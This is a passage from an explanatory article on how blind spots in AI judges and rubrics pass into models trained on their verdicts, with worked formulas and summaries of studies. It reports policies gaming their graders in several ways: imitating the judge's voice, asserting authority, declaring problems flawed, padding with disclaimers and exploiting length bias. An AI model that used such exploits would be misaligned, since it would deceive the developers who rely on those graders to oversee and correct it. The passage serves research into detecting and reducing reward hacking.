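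Discussion can correct mistakes that a vote leaves in place. In TASTE, one researcher had misread the proposal in 17% of disagreements and did not know about relevant earlier work in another 9%, and a colleague can point out either problem. Among strongly confident judgments, agreement with researchers outside the discussion was 59% before it and 68% after. Across all confidence levels, agreement was 53% before and 49% after, so discussion alone did not make the group's judgments more consistent. Many disagreements came from different expectations about how a technique would perform (23%) or different views about how much importance, tractability and novelty should count (21%), which rereading the proposal would not settle.

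## How does a blind spot pass into a model trained on an evaluator's verdicts?

If a panel of evaluators shares a blind spot, it scores some answers wrongly. If developers use those scores as rewards, training makes such answers more common. The size of the effect depends on how much weight the evaluator gives each quality and on which qualities tend to occur together in the policy's answers.

### Why accuracy can fall even when it is rewarded

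Developers usually limit how far training can move the policy by subtracting a penalty from the reward. Training then tries to maximise this total:

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting policy and π is the trained one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much their probabilities for the possible responses differ, and β sets the size of the penalty. For any one request, the best policy gives a response y this probability:

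π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

R(y) is the reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. No policy can do better than π*, because the total for any policy π is β log Z − β × KL(π, π*), which is highest when π = π*. With β = 0.5, one extra point of reward makes a response e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable relative to the others.

Now suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of style and accuracy, as in the cake formula. Suppose also that the two have a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution in the starting policy's responses, with covariance matrix Σ. Multiplying that distribution by exp(R/β) gives another normal distribution with the same Σ, and its means have moved by Σw/β, where w is the list of weights. If both properties have a variance of 1 and their correlation is ρ, the two shifts are:

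style shift = (w_style + ρ × w_accuracy) / β

accuracy shift = (w_accuracy + ρ × w_style) / β

Each property therefore shifts partly because the evaluator rewards it and partly because it tends to accompany something else that the evaluator rewards. The table shows these shifts, in standard deviations, for an evaluator with a weight of 0.8 on style and 0.1 on accuracy when β is 0.5.

| Correlation between style and accuracy | Style shift | Accuracy shift |
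|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | +1.66 | +0.68 |
| 0 | +1.60 | +0.20 |
| −0.125 | +1.58 | 0 |
| −0.3 | +1.54 | −0.28 |

In the last row, accuracy falls even though the evaluator rewards it. The correlation could be negative if, for example, more impressive responses make more claims and so contain more errors. The small reward for accuracy then doesn't offset the accuracy lost by optimizing for style. If the evaluator didn't detect accuracy at all (a weight of 0), accuracy would fall by 0.48.

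The measured reward does not show this, because it rises by 0.8 × 1.54 − 0.1 × 0.28 = 1.20. Under a reference standard with the two weights swapped, the same change is worth 0.1 × 1.54 − 0.8 × 0.28 = −0.07, so the responses have become slightly worse. This is the simplest form of reward hacking. A smaller β makes both shifts proportionally larger.

Real properties are not normally distributed, and their correlation can change as the policy moves away from its starting point. The formula is therefore more useful for showing the direction of a blind spot's effect than for predicting its size.

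Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use the same formula for the best policy to study what happens when a developer corrects one bias. They trained a small Llama model on a reward model's scores minus a penalty for each token. As they raised the penalty, average response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change.

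Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already score lower. Shorter answers may also be less accurate because they leave less room for reasoning, so overconfidence may not have caused the errors. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so training on an imperfect reward model doesn't always do visible damage.

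### GRPO

That experiment used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm that moves a policy towards higher rewards in small steps. GRPO usually scores responses in groups of about eight, and many developers add the KL penalty. It works like the earlier RLAIF example, except that after subtracting the group's mean from each score, it also divides by the group's standard deviation. The four scores in that example become +1.18, +0.39, 0 and −1.57. The division enlarges small differences. If an evaluator misses an error in all four responses and scores them 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80 because it slightly prefers the first one's tidier layout, that response gets +1.73.

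### What a policy takes to new questions

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) carried out 814 training runs to find out which lessons from its grader a policy also applies elsewhere. They used GRPO to train two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always scored 0.5. Answering therefore had the higher expected score only when the grader was more than 50% likely to accept the answer. Yue and Vance trained each policy on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 others.

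Five of the graders were judges about as large as the policies. Each estimated the probability that a policy's answer was correct, without a reference answer. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the judge Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70–80% of the untrained policies' answers, including many wrong ones, and the policies trained on its verdicts learned to answer nearly everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the thresholds. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35% of answers.

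Judges' mistakes about single answers mostly didn't carry over to new questions, because a policy that has learned one particular wrong answer can't reuse it for a different question. On the training questions, judges accepted wrong answers from the policies trained on their verdicts 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points.

Correct verdicts did not help much on new questions either. Yue and Vance compared the trained policies with untrained ones that followed a simple rule. The untrained policies wrote 32 answers to each question and declined the questions on which their answers agreed least. Policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points lower than these on a 100-point scale. Those trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge, scored 0.3 points higher, which is within the margin of error. The graders' knowledge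 led to about one more correct answer in a hundred. A reward can only reinforce answers the policy already gives, so it cannot supply a fact the policy lacks.

### Former capitals

Judges' doubts about a whole kind of question had much larger effects. Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 of the 270 former states that Yue and Vance asked about, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. None of the 270 appeared in the training questions. The next table shows how many of these 187 capitals Llama declined to give after training. The last column is the reward on new factual questions, recalculated with correct verdicts and scaled so that 100 means every answer is right.

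| Grader used in training | Known former capitals declined | Reward with correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained Llama) | – | 80.7 |
| Answer key | 2% | 83.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 84.2 |
| Qwen judge shown the reference answer | 0% | 85.9 |
| Qwen judge, usual threshold | 0% | 81.7 |
| Qwen judge, accepting 50% of answers | 88% | 74.3 |
| Qwen judge, accepting 35% of answers | 98% | 69.0 |

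The policy trained by the strictest Qwen judge still answered 99% of the questions about present-day states. It had also retained most of the former capitals it declined to name, since it gave the right answer for 94% of them when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

A few training examples caused the failure. The training questions asked about 17 capitals of former states, and Llama got 12 right. The judge rejected 11 of these correct answers, often despite rating them as very likely to be right. It gave "Rome" a 96% probability of being right for the Roman Republic, but at the strictest setting it accepted only answers above 98%. The developer's threshold therefore contributed to the failure, along with the judge's uncertainty.

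To test this explanation, Yue and Vance built a grader that copied the Qwen judge's rejections at a more lenient threshold, where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did. They then set the verdicts on the 12 correct answers by hand and changed nothing else. Llama declined 5% of the former capitals it knew when all 12 answers were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. The rates in individual runs were 0%, 1% and 13% with the answers accepted, and 79%, 93% and 100% with them rejected.

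### Why declining pays

A judge that accepts one right answer in twelve makes declining the better choice, even for a policy that is certain of the answer. If the policy treats all questions about former capitals alike, its average rewards are:

answering correctly: (1/12) × 1 = 0.08

saying "I don't know": 0.5

GRPO acts on this difference as soon as a refusal appears in a group. Suppose the policy writes eight replies to the question about Rome. Seven give the right answer and get a reward of 0, and one says "I don't know" and gets 0.5. The refusal then has an advantage of +2.65, and each correct answer has an advantage of −0.38.

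The policies generalised beyond the eleven questions whose answers the judge rejects, and they separated former states from present-day ones more sharply than their judges did. One strict judge, OLMo-2-13B, rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about the unseen former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The policy it trained declined 89% of the questions about the former states and 5% of those about present-day ones.

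Average reward doesn't fully explain how often the models decline. Declining earns a higher average reward than answering only if the grader rejects more than six of the twelve answers. But in another test, based on a stricter judge's verdicts, Llama declined on 85% of the unseen capitals with only four answers rejected. The judge's strictness accounted for some of this caution, since Llama declined on 31% even with none of the twelve rejected. Qwen was closer to the prediction, declining on 41% with four rejected and 81% with eight.

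Strictness also accounts for part of the loss in the earlier table. Llama lost 98% of the former capitals under the strictest Qwen judge. It still lost about half when Yue and Vance instead rejected right answers at random, keeping the overall rate of declining the same. At the more lenient threshold, the judge's choice of which answers to reject explained a much larger share of the loss. Llama lost 42% of the capitals under the Qwen judge and about 5% under random rejections.

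A developer who monitored only overall rates could easily miss the problem. In the test with the twelve verdicts, Llama declined 8% of ordinary test questions when the grader accepted all twelve answers and 6% when it rejected them. The blind spot also extended beyond capitals. On new questions of the form "In what country is X?", policies trained by strict judges declined 83% of those Llama had been sure of and right about, compared with 42% under random rejections and 3% under the answer key.

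### A vote of judges and the policy's own vote

A majority vote of the five judges did not help, because the judges tended to reject the same answers. When the panel was set to accept 35% of answers, it rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct ones, depending on the policy. The trained policies then declined to name 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former capitals they could name before training. Overall, though, the panel distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than its members did. A more lenient panel would have rejected only two to four of the twelve, but the researchers did not train a policy with it.

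They had more success without a judge. Before training, they had the policy answer each training question 32 times. If at least 20 of the answers agreed, they rewarded the policy for giving that answer. Otherwise they rewarded it only for saying "I don't know". Averaged over both policies and three datasets, this method scored within 0.2 points of training with the answer key. The policies declined only 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the questions about former capitals.

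This method rewards any mistake that the policy makes consistently. On TriviaQA, Qwen was so overconfident that its answers were right only half the time even when 29 of the 32 agreed, and training on its own vote scored 3.4 points lower than training on the answer key. Requiring 27 matching answers fixed this, but a developer needs some questions with known answers to choose that threshold. Policies trained with a better grader, Sonnet, still scored 2.0 points higher on average than those trained on their own votes.

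All of these results come from short answers and models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. A KL penalty also kept the policies close to their starting points. In an attempt to repeat the study on a task about when to refuse requests, the judges' rejections did not cluster in particular categories. So it is uncertain whether the same thing happens with longer, open-ended responses.

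### More convincing errors in mathematics

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own verdicts on answers to school mathematics problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote several answers to every problem and judged them without a reference. It then trained on pairs of answers, one it had accepted and one it had rejected. Zhou required short answers with little reasoning, which kept accuracy low and left the model many errors to judge.

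On problems the model had not trained on, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The judge accepted 65% of wrong answers at the start and 91% by the end. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the known solution, accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the judge did not become more lenient, so the problem came from the judge's verdicts rather than the training method.

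The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy follows from the two kinds of error:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers accepted) − accuracy × (share of right answers rejected)

The gap can never be larger than 1 − accuracy, so the danger is greatest on tasks that a policy usually gets wrong and small on tasks that it nearly always gets right. When Zhou let the same model reason at length, its accuracy started at 84% and the gap after training was only 9 points.

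Judges that played no part in the training also accepted a larger share of wrong answers after it. The share rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge, from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge and from 57% to 77% for a larger Qwen model. When Zhou used three judges from different families as the reward and required a unanimous verdict, training raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%.

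Zhou got far better results by having the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. On a sample of 128 problems, the judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution. This judge could solve about 93% of the problems. On programming tasks, answering first helped the larger judges but made the smallest one slightly worse, because its own solutions were mostly wrong. This last result fits Krumdick and colleagues' warning about judges that use their own wrong answers as a reference.

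Zhou's results seem to conflict with those of Yue and Vance, in which mistakes about single answers hardly affected new questions. The results probably differ because a mathematical solution includes an explanation. A policy can apply a convincing way of setting out a calculation to any problem, whereas it can't reuse a wrong answer about a country's capital. Yue and Vance also found that the form of an answer carries over, as policies trained with a grader that rewarded long answers wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

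### Does a better judge train a better policy?

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen policies with GRPO against judges of various sizes, again on school mathematics and without reference answers. One accepted solution was correct until the last sum, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41. The table shows six of the judges, all used to train the smaller policy. AUC measures how well the judge separated right answers from wrong ones before training, where 0.5 means guessing. The other columns give figures before and after 150 training steps.

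| Judge | AUC | Answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Better judges did less damage, but none of the 12 combinations of judge and policy raised average accuracy by more than 4 points at any stage. Directly rewarding correct answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points. It made no clear difference to the smaller policy, so the judges didn't cause that policy's lack of improvement. They probably did cause the steep declines, because the smaller policy's accuracy stayed at 32% when it trained on correct verdicts.

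Wang's set-up was easy to exploit because the judges answered yes or no without reasoning and no KL penalty restrained the policies. Wang also asked whether a judge is safer when it is much more capable than the policy. Two planned comparisons suggested that it is not, though twelve combinations are too few to settle the question. The smaller policy fooled the 3B judge 3.5 times sooner than the larger policy fooled the 7B judge, even though the 3B judge had the larger capability advantage over its policy.

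A judge's usefulness in training depends on more than its accuracy. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges apply rubrics to answers about medicine and science, either marking each criterion true or false or rating it from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings matched the reference labels less often than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings. Yet policies trained on the ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons.

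A likely reason is that true-or-false verdicts often gave several responses in a GRPO group the same total score, so the policy learned nothing from the differences between them. A somewhat less accurate judge can train the policy better if it gives more of the responses different scores.

The gains were small, typically one or two points out of a hundred. GPT-OSS-120B, a model from the same family as the judge, produced the final scores. It was also one of three models whose majority vote supplied the reference labels. If these models share a blind spot, a policy that learned to exploit it would look better on this test.

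### Evidence from larger models

The published experiment closest to the scale of a commercial model comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which had no reference answers. The trained model started slightly below the judge's own accuracy of 67% and reached 72.6%, so it learned something from the judge, unlike the small models in Zhou's and Wang's experiments. Its accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising.

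The policy had found ways to influence the judge that had nothing to do with mathematics. It wrote in an authoritative tone, declared problems flawed, and added comments imitating the judge's voice. These imitations appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Giving the judge two solutions at once to compare made the problem develop faster.

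Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, which was the same model with a different prompt. The critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution, which encouraged it to point out errors the judge might miss. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 77.3% for training on correct verdicts. The policy also stopped imitating the judge. But in early tests without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for longer text. The researchers limited critiques to 150 words or fewer, and they think a critic without such restrictions would usually learn to fool the judge.

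Evidence about length comes from other large training runs. *Writing-Zero* (2025) compares creative-writing models with 32 billion parameters. The one trained with GRPO on a reward model's scores wrote more than three times as much explanation and praise of its own work as one trained on example texts. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on one benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version that adjusted the reward for length kept the average at 1,178 tokens while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so most of the extra text was probably unnecessary.

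MiniMax met the same problem while training a model that it released. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the developers first tried to remove the length bias from their generative reward model in advance, by varying its training data and adding adversarial examples. These fixes often looked adequate in offline tests but failed once training began. The developers therefore tracked length throughout training and recalibrated the reward model whenever the policy started to exploit it. They could track length because software can count the tokens in every response. Invented facts and missing warnings are much harder to track, because counting them requires another evaluator, which may have the same blind spot.

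## What happens when the scoring criteria leave a property out?

Training with a judge that applies its criteria perfectly can still make a model worse if the criteria omit something important. If the cake rubric never mentions correct conversions, a policy trained on it may get the oven temperature wrong more often than before, because the material the rubric rewards can introduce errors.

### Why developers adopted rubrics

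An overall score doesn't show what the judge rewarded, which may have been mostly length or style. A rubric divides the score into requirements that a developer can read and correct. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, describes rubrics as easier to interpret and control than a single rating, and tests whether they also prevent reward hacking. The reward is the usual weighted sum. Each criterion is either met or not, and the weights of those met are added up and divided by the total weight, so a perfect response scores 1.

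Suppose the cake rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. Nine each require the recipe to include a particular item, such as storage tips, and the tenth requires it to have no errors. A recipe that includes five of the nine items and has no errors scores 0.6. If the policy adds material that meets three more criteria but gets the oven temperature wrong, the score rises to 0.8. Further errors don't lower the score, because the recipe has already failed the tenth criterion.

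### Errors by the grader

Mahmoud and colleagues first measured how much damage comes from graders that misapply a rubric. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with rubrics from RubricHub, a public collection written by language models. In each field, GPT-4o mini supplied the reward in one run and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger grader, in another. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same responses, so any gap between the training reward and the panel's had to come from the grader, not the criteria.

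Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit. They calculated what share of that credit, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Grader in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in training with the weak grader, the medical policy was therefore mostly learning to earn credit that the panel thought it didn't deserve. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the medical policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 under the weak grader, then slipped to 0.277. Under the strong grader, it ended at 0.316.

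Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when a response met only part of a requirement (36% of cases), implied the required point without stating it (35%), or made a related but less precise point (29%).

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without the panel. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those responses were under the policy without it. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write that way unprompted. It tracked the panel's reward closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and stopped shrinking when the weak grader's policy stopped improving. But the measure compares the policy only with what it would write to satisfy the rubric, so it can't reveal a property that the rubric omits.

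### A good grader with an incomplete rubric

The researchers then compared the original model with the one that the strong grader had trained in medicine. When the panel's judges used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three judges compared the responses without a rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated both models from 1 to 7:

| Quality, judged without the rubric | Original | Trained | Change |
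|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cause by having a model sort 12,956 criteria by what they check. Presence-based criteria, which reward a response for containing something such as a fact, a disclaimer or clear formatting, made up 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which reward a response for avoiding something such as false statements, made up 8.6%, and the rest was unclassified.

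| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met by original | Met by trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and formatting | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| No unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| No errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

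The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer. The only category that got worse was one in which the policy has to leave things out. With these weights, a response that failed every absence-based criterion would lose less than a tenth of the available reward on average.

The average response nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. As responses met more presence-based criteria, they also made more claims and more incorrect claims, but the share of claims that were wrong hardly changed. The judges score factual correctness by the number of false claims rather than their share, giving a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four, so much of the fall in factual correctness may come from the policy saying more. The extra false claims still matter, because a steady error rate does not help a patient who acts on one of them.

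The judges' instructions also favoured the original model's style, because they required a response with many items and several errors to score below a shorter, fully accurate one. This standard is reasonable, but the 78.4% figure partly reflects it.

Mahmoud and colleagues stress that their evidence about the rubrics' structure is correlational. They did not train a second policy on rubrics with more absence-based criteria, and they ran each configuration only once. On HealthBench questions, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24, which they consider consistent with HealthBench's more balanced criteria, 22.5% of which are absence-based by weight. But that balance can't explain the smaller fall, because the policy had trained on the same RubricHub rubrics and the judges who gave these ratings saw no criteria. A more likely reason is that responses to these questions were only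 1.7 times as long after training.

### Adding the missing criteria

Adding criteria for what the rubric omits helped only slightly in *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The paper used the same policy and medical rubrics but added two criteria to every rubric, one requiring each part of the response to be necessary and the other requiring each claim to be correct. The trained model beat the original in only 3.1% of comparisons with the standard reward and 4.3% with the two extra criteria. Giving more weight to the existing absence-based criteria raised this to 8.5%.

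*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers the explanation that, in a weighted sum, a response can make up for failing an important criterion by meeting several easy ones. The researchers tested this before any training by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

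They then trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scored it in two ways. Coverage is the HealthBench score that developers usually publish. The other score uses separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether a response states an emergency referral clearly. Told "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. The researchers next changed how the reward combined the criteria, while leaving the wording of each criterion alone in all but the last row:

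| Reward used in training | Coverage | Physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score after reading the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shortening the responses hardly helped, so length alone did not cause the loss. Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of it, which shows that summing them causes part of the loss. The researchers attribute the other two thirds to the addition that remains between groups, but criteria that nobody wrote could also account for some of it. The pattern also depends on the task. In creative and practical writing, training on a weighted sum raised the equivalent score by 16 points.

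### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

Ryu and colleagues point out that a rubric score resembles recall, since it measures how much of the desired content a response includes. Nothing in it corresponds to precision, the share of the included content that belongs there. Their reward, FORK, adds this in four steps:

1. A model splits the response into units of about one sentence.
2. For each criterion that the response meets, a grader identifies the units that contribute to it. The criterion has one credit, which those units share equally, so four sentences that repeat the oven temperature get a quarter each.
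3. The grader sets a threshold, and units whose total credit reaches it count as necessary.
4. The grader separately marks each unit as factually correct or not.

Precision, P, is the share of units that are both necessary and correct. FORK combines it with the rubric coverage, R, in an F-score:

F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

With β = 1, the two count equally, and a larger β gives more weight to coverage. Suppose one recipe covers 80% of the rubric in 20 sentences, of which 8 are necessary and correct. Its precision is 0.4, and its reward is:

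2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 0.53

A shorter recipe covers 70% of the rubric in 10 sentences, 7 of which are necessary and correct. Its precision and coverage are both 0.7, so its reward is also 0.7. Under the standard reward, the longer recipe would score higher, at 0.8 to 0.7.

These are the results in medicine, with GPT-5.4 as the final judge. The win rates are against the original model, and coverage, precision and length are for RubricHub questions.

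| Training reward | Coverage | Precision | Characters | Win rate, RubricHub | Win rate, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – | – |
| Standard coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7 | 26.8 | 8,736 | 10.6% | 22.1% |
| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 3,584 | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

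OnlineRubrics, an earlier method, adds criteria during training by comparing the policy's responses with another model's. The paper's abstract presents improvements from 10.6% to 68.0% and from 22.1% to 74.1% as gains over the original coverage reward, but 10.6% and 22.1% are the results for OnlineRubrics. The gains over the standard reward are larger.

FORK mostly reversed the drop in accuracy that coverage training causes. GPT-5.4 rated factual correctness at 4.90 for the original model, 3.77 after standard training and 4.81 after FORK. Ratings for completeness and safety, however, rose above the original model's.

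The overall preference reward did nearly as well as FORK in the comparisons. For this reward, a grader picks the better of two responses, considering coverage, necessity and correctness without adding up separate scores. Its win rate is high partly because it trains the policy to beat the original model, which is also what the test measures. FORK's clearer advantage is that it covers more of the rubric.

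FORK's precision term discourages padding as well as useful content that the rubric's writer forgot, because a sentence that addresses none of the criteria counts as unnecessary. If the rubric for a walnut cake omits the allergy warning, adding the warning to a recipe lowers its precision.

### Capping the credit

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) addresses graders that credit responses for content they don't contain. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure, and the rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The response only notes that guidelines vary by region, yet the grader marks the criterion as met.

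They tested how common this is by editing 1,000 responses. After GPT-5.5 removed all the content a criterion required, GPT-4o mini still gave credit for that criterion in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4 mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 removed only generic statements, the two graders still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Asking about one specific requirement helped judges find omissions in medical notes, but it evidently isn't enough when the grader is small and the criteria are loosely worded.

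MetaRubric has the grader give three scores for each criterion, and it uses the lowest:

credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

Satisfaction is whether the response meets the requirement, coverage is whether it contains the required content, and support is whether the evidence backs it up. If a recipe says only to use "a suitable Celsius temperature", it scores 0 for coverage on the temperature criterion and gets no credit for that criterion.

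The total also can't exceed a score for how well evidence supports all of the response's claims, including those no criterion mentions. Another factor can halve the reward if the response is irrelevant, incoherent or padded. Because both terms apply to the whole response, these properties can't get lost among dozens of criteria, as they could in Ryu and colleagues' longer rubrics. The method also revises unclear criteria during training, gives more weight to criteria the policy often fails, and rewards responses from which a small model can answer factual questions.

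On PubMedQA, which has 500 test questions with known answers, Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% after ordinary GRPO and 76.8% after MetaRubric. But DAPO, a variant of GRPO without MetaRubric's changes to the reward, reached 76.6%, one question fewer. For the other two models Fan and Yoon trained, MetaRubric beat the best alternative by 1.2 and 1.8 points, with one run each. Removing the evidence checks lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy score on the hardest HealthBench questions by 1.22 points. The checks seem to help a little, and the improvement over ordinary GRPO exaggerates their effect.

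### Hiding criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler method. At each training step, it removes a random 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria before calculating the reward. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary, then raises the reward only at some steps.

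GPT-4o mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy on separate benchmarks every 20 steps. In medicine, Sonnet's score for the ordinary Qwen3-8B policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. The next table shows Sonnet's average scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600:

| Criteria removed | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
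| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the ordinary policy lost 21.5 points from its peak, and the policy with 50% dropout lost 16.4. In medicine, removing 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower score than removing none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. Removing similar criteria together, so that no near-duplicate remained to reward the same exploit, added another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

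The medical gains are small compared with the variation between runs. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, 50% dropout appeared to raise the score from 23.2% to 26.2%, but a second run with the same settings scored 23.1%. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing, though it comes from single runs.

Dropout can't reward a property that no criterion mentions. The benchmarks use different criteria from the training rubrics, but HealthBench's criteria also mostly check what a response contains, so a higher HealthBench score doesn't show that the policy stopped padding its answers. The method is better suited to grader errors than to incomplete rubrics.

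### When the final standard is another AI grader

Nearly all of these results depend on one model's judgment of another. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical and science experts on about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels in each field. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on an F1 measure averaged over passes and fails. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training grader, scored 80.2 and 80.1. It was as good as the panel by the experts' standard, so the panel was not necessarily right when it rejected a fifth of that grader's new credits. The weak grader scored 76.3 and 74.5, but a fixed difference in accuracy wouldn't by itself explain why the panel rejected more and more of its credits.

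That comparison tested only whether the panel applied criteria correctly. It did not test the preferences given without a rubric, which support the claim that quality fell. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), which describes a medical model trained with rubrics, also compares its graders with doctors' labels, but cautions that the comparison does not fully rule out bias in the reward model.

Without a rubric, judges can disagree about which response is better. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained medical model in 65.7% of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 93.6%. In science, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model in only 1.2% of pairs, while Luna preferred it in 90.3%. A researcher with only one of these judges would have reported the science training as either a clear success or a clear failure.

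The judge's instructions also affect win rates. Ryu and colleagues used Mahmoud and colleagues' prompt for their main results, then repeated some comparisons with a second prompt. With the second prompt, FORK's win rate on RubricHub questions rose from 68.0% to 84.8%. The win rate of a variant that measures precision with criteria written before training rose from 20.7% to 88.6%, although the model was the same. Ryu and colleagues did not test the standard coverage reward with the second prompt, so its 3.1% win rate comes only from the first, which penalises long lists with errors.

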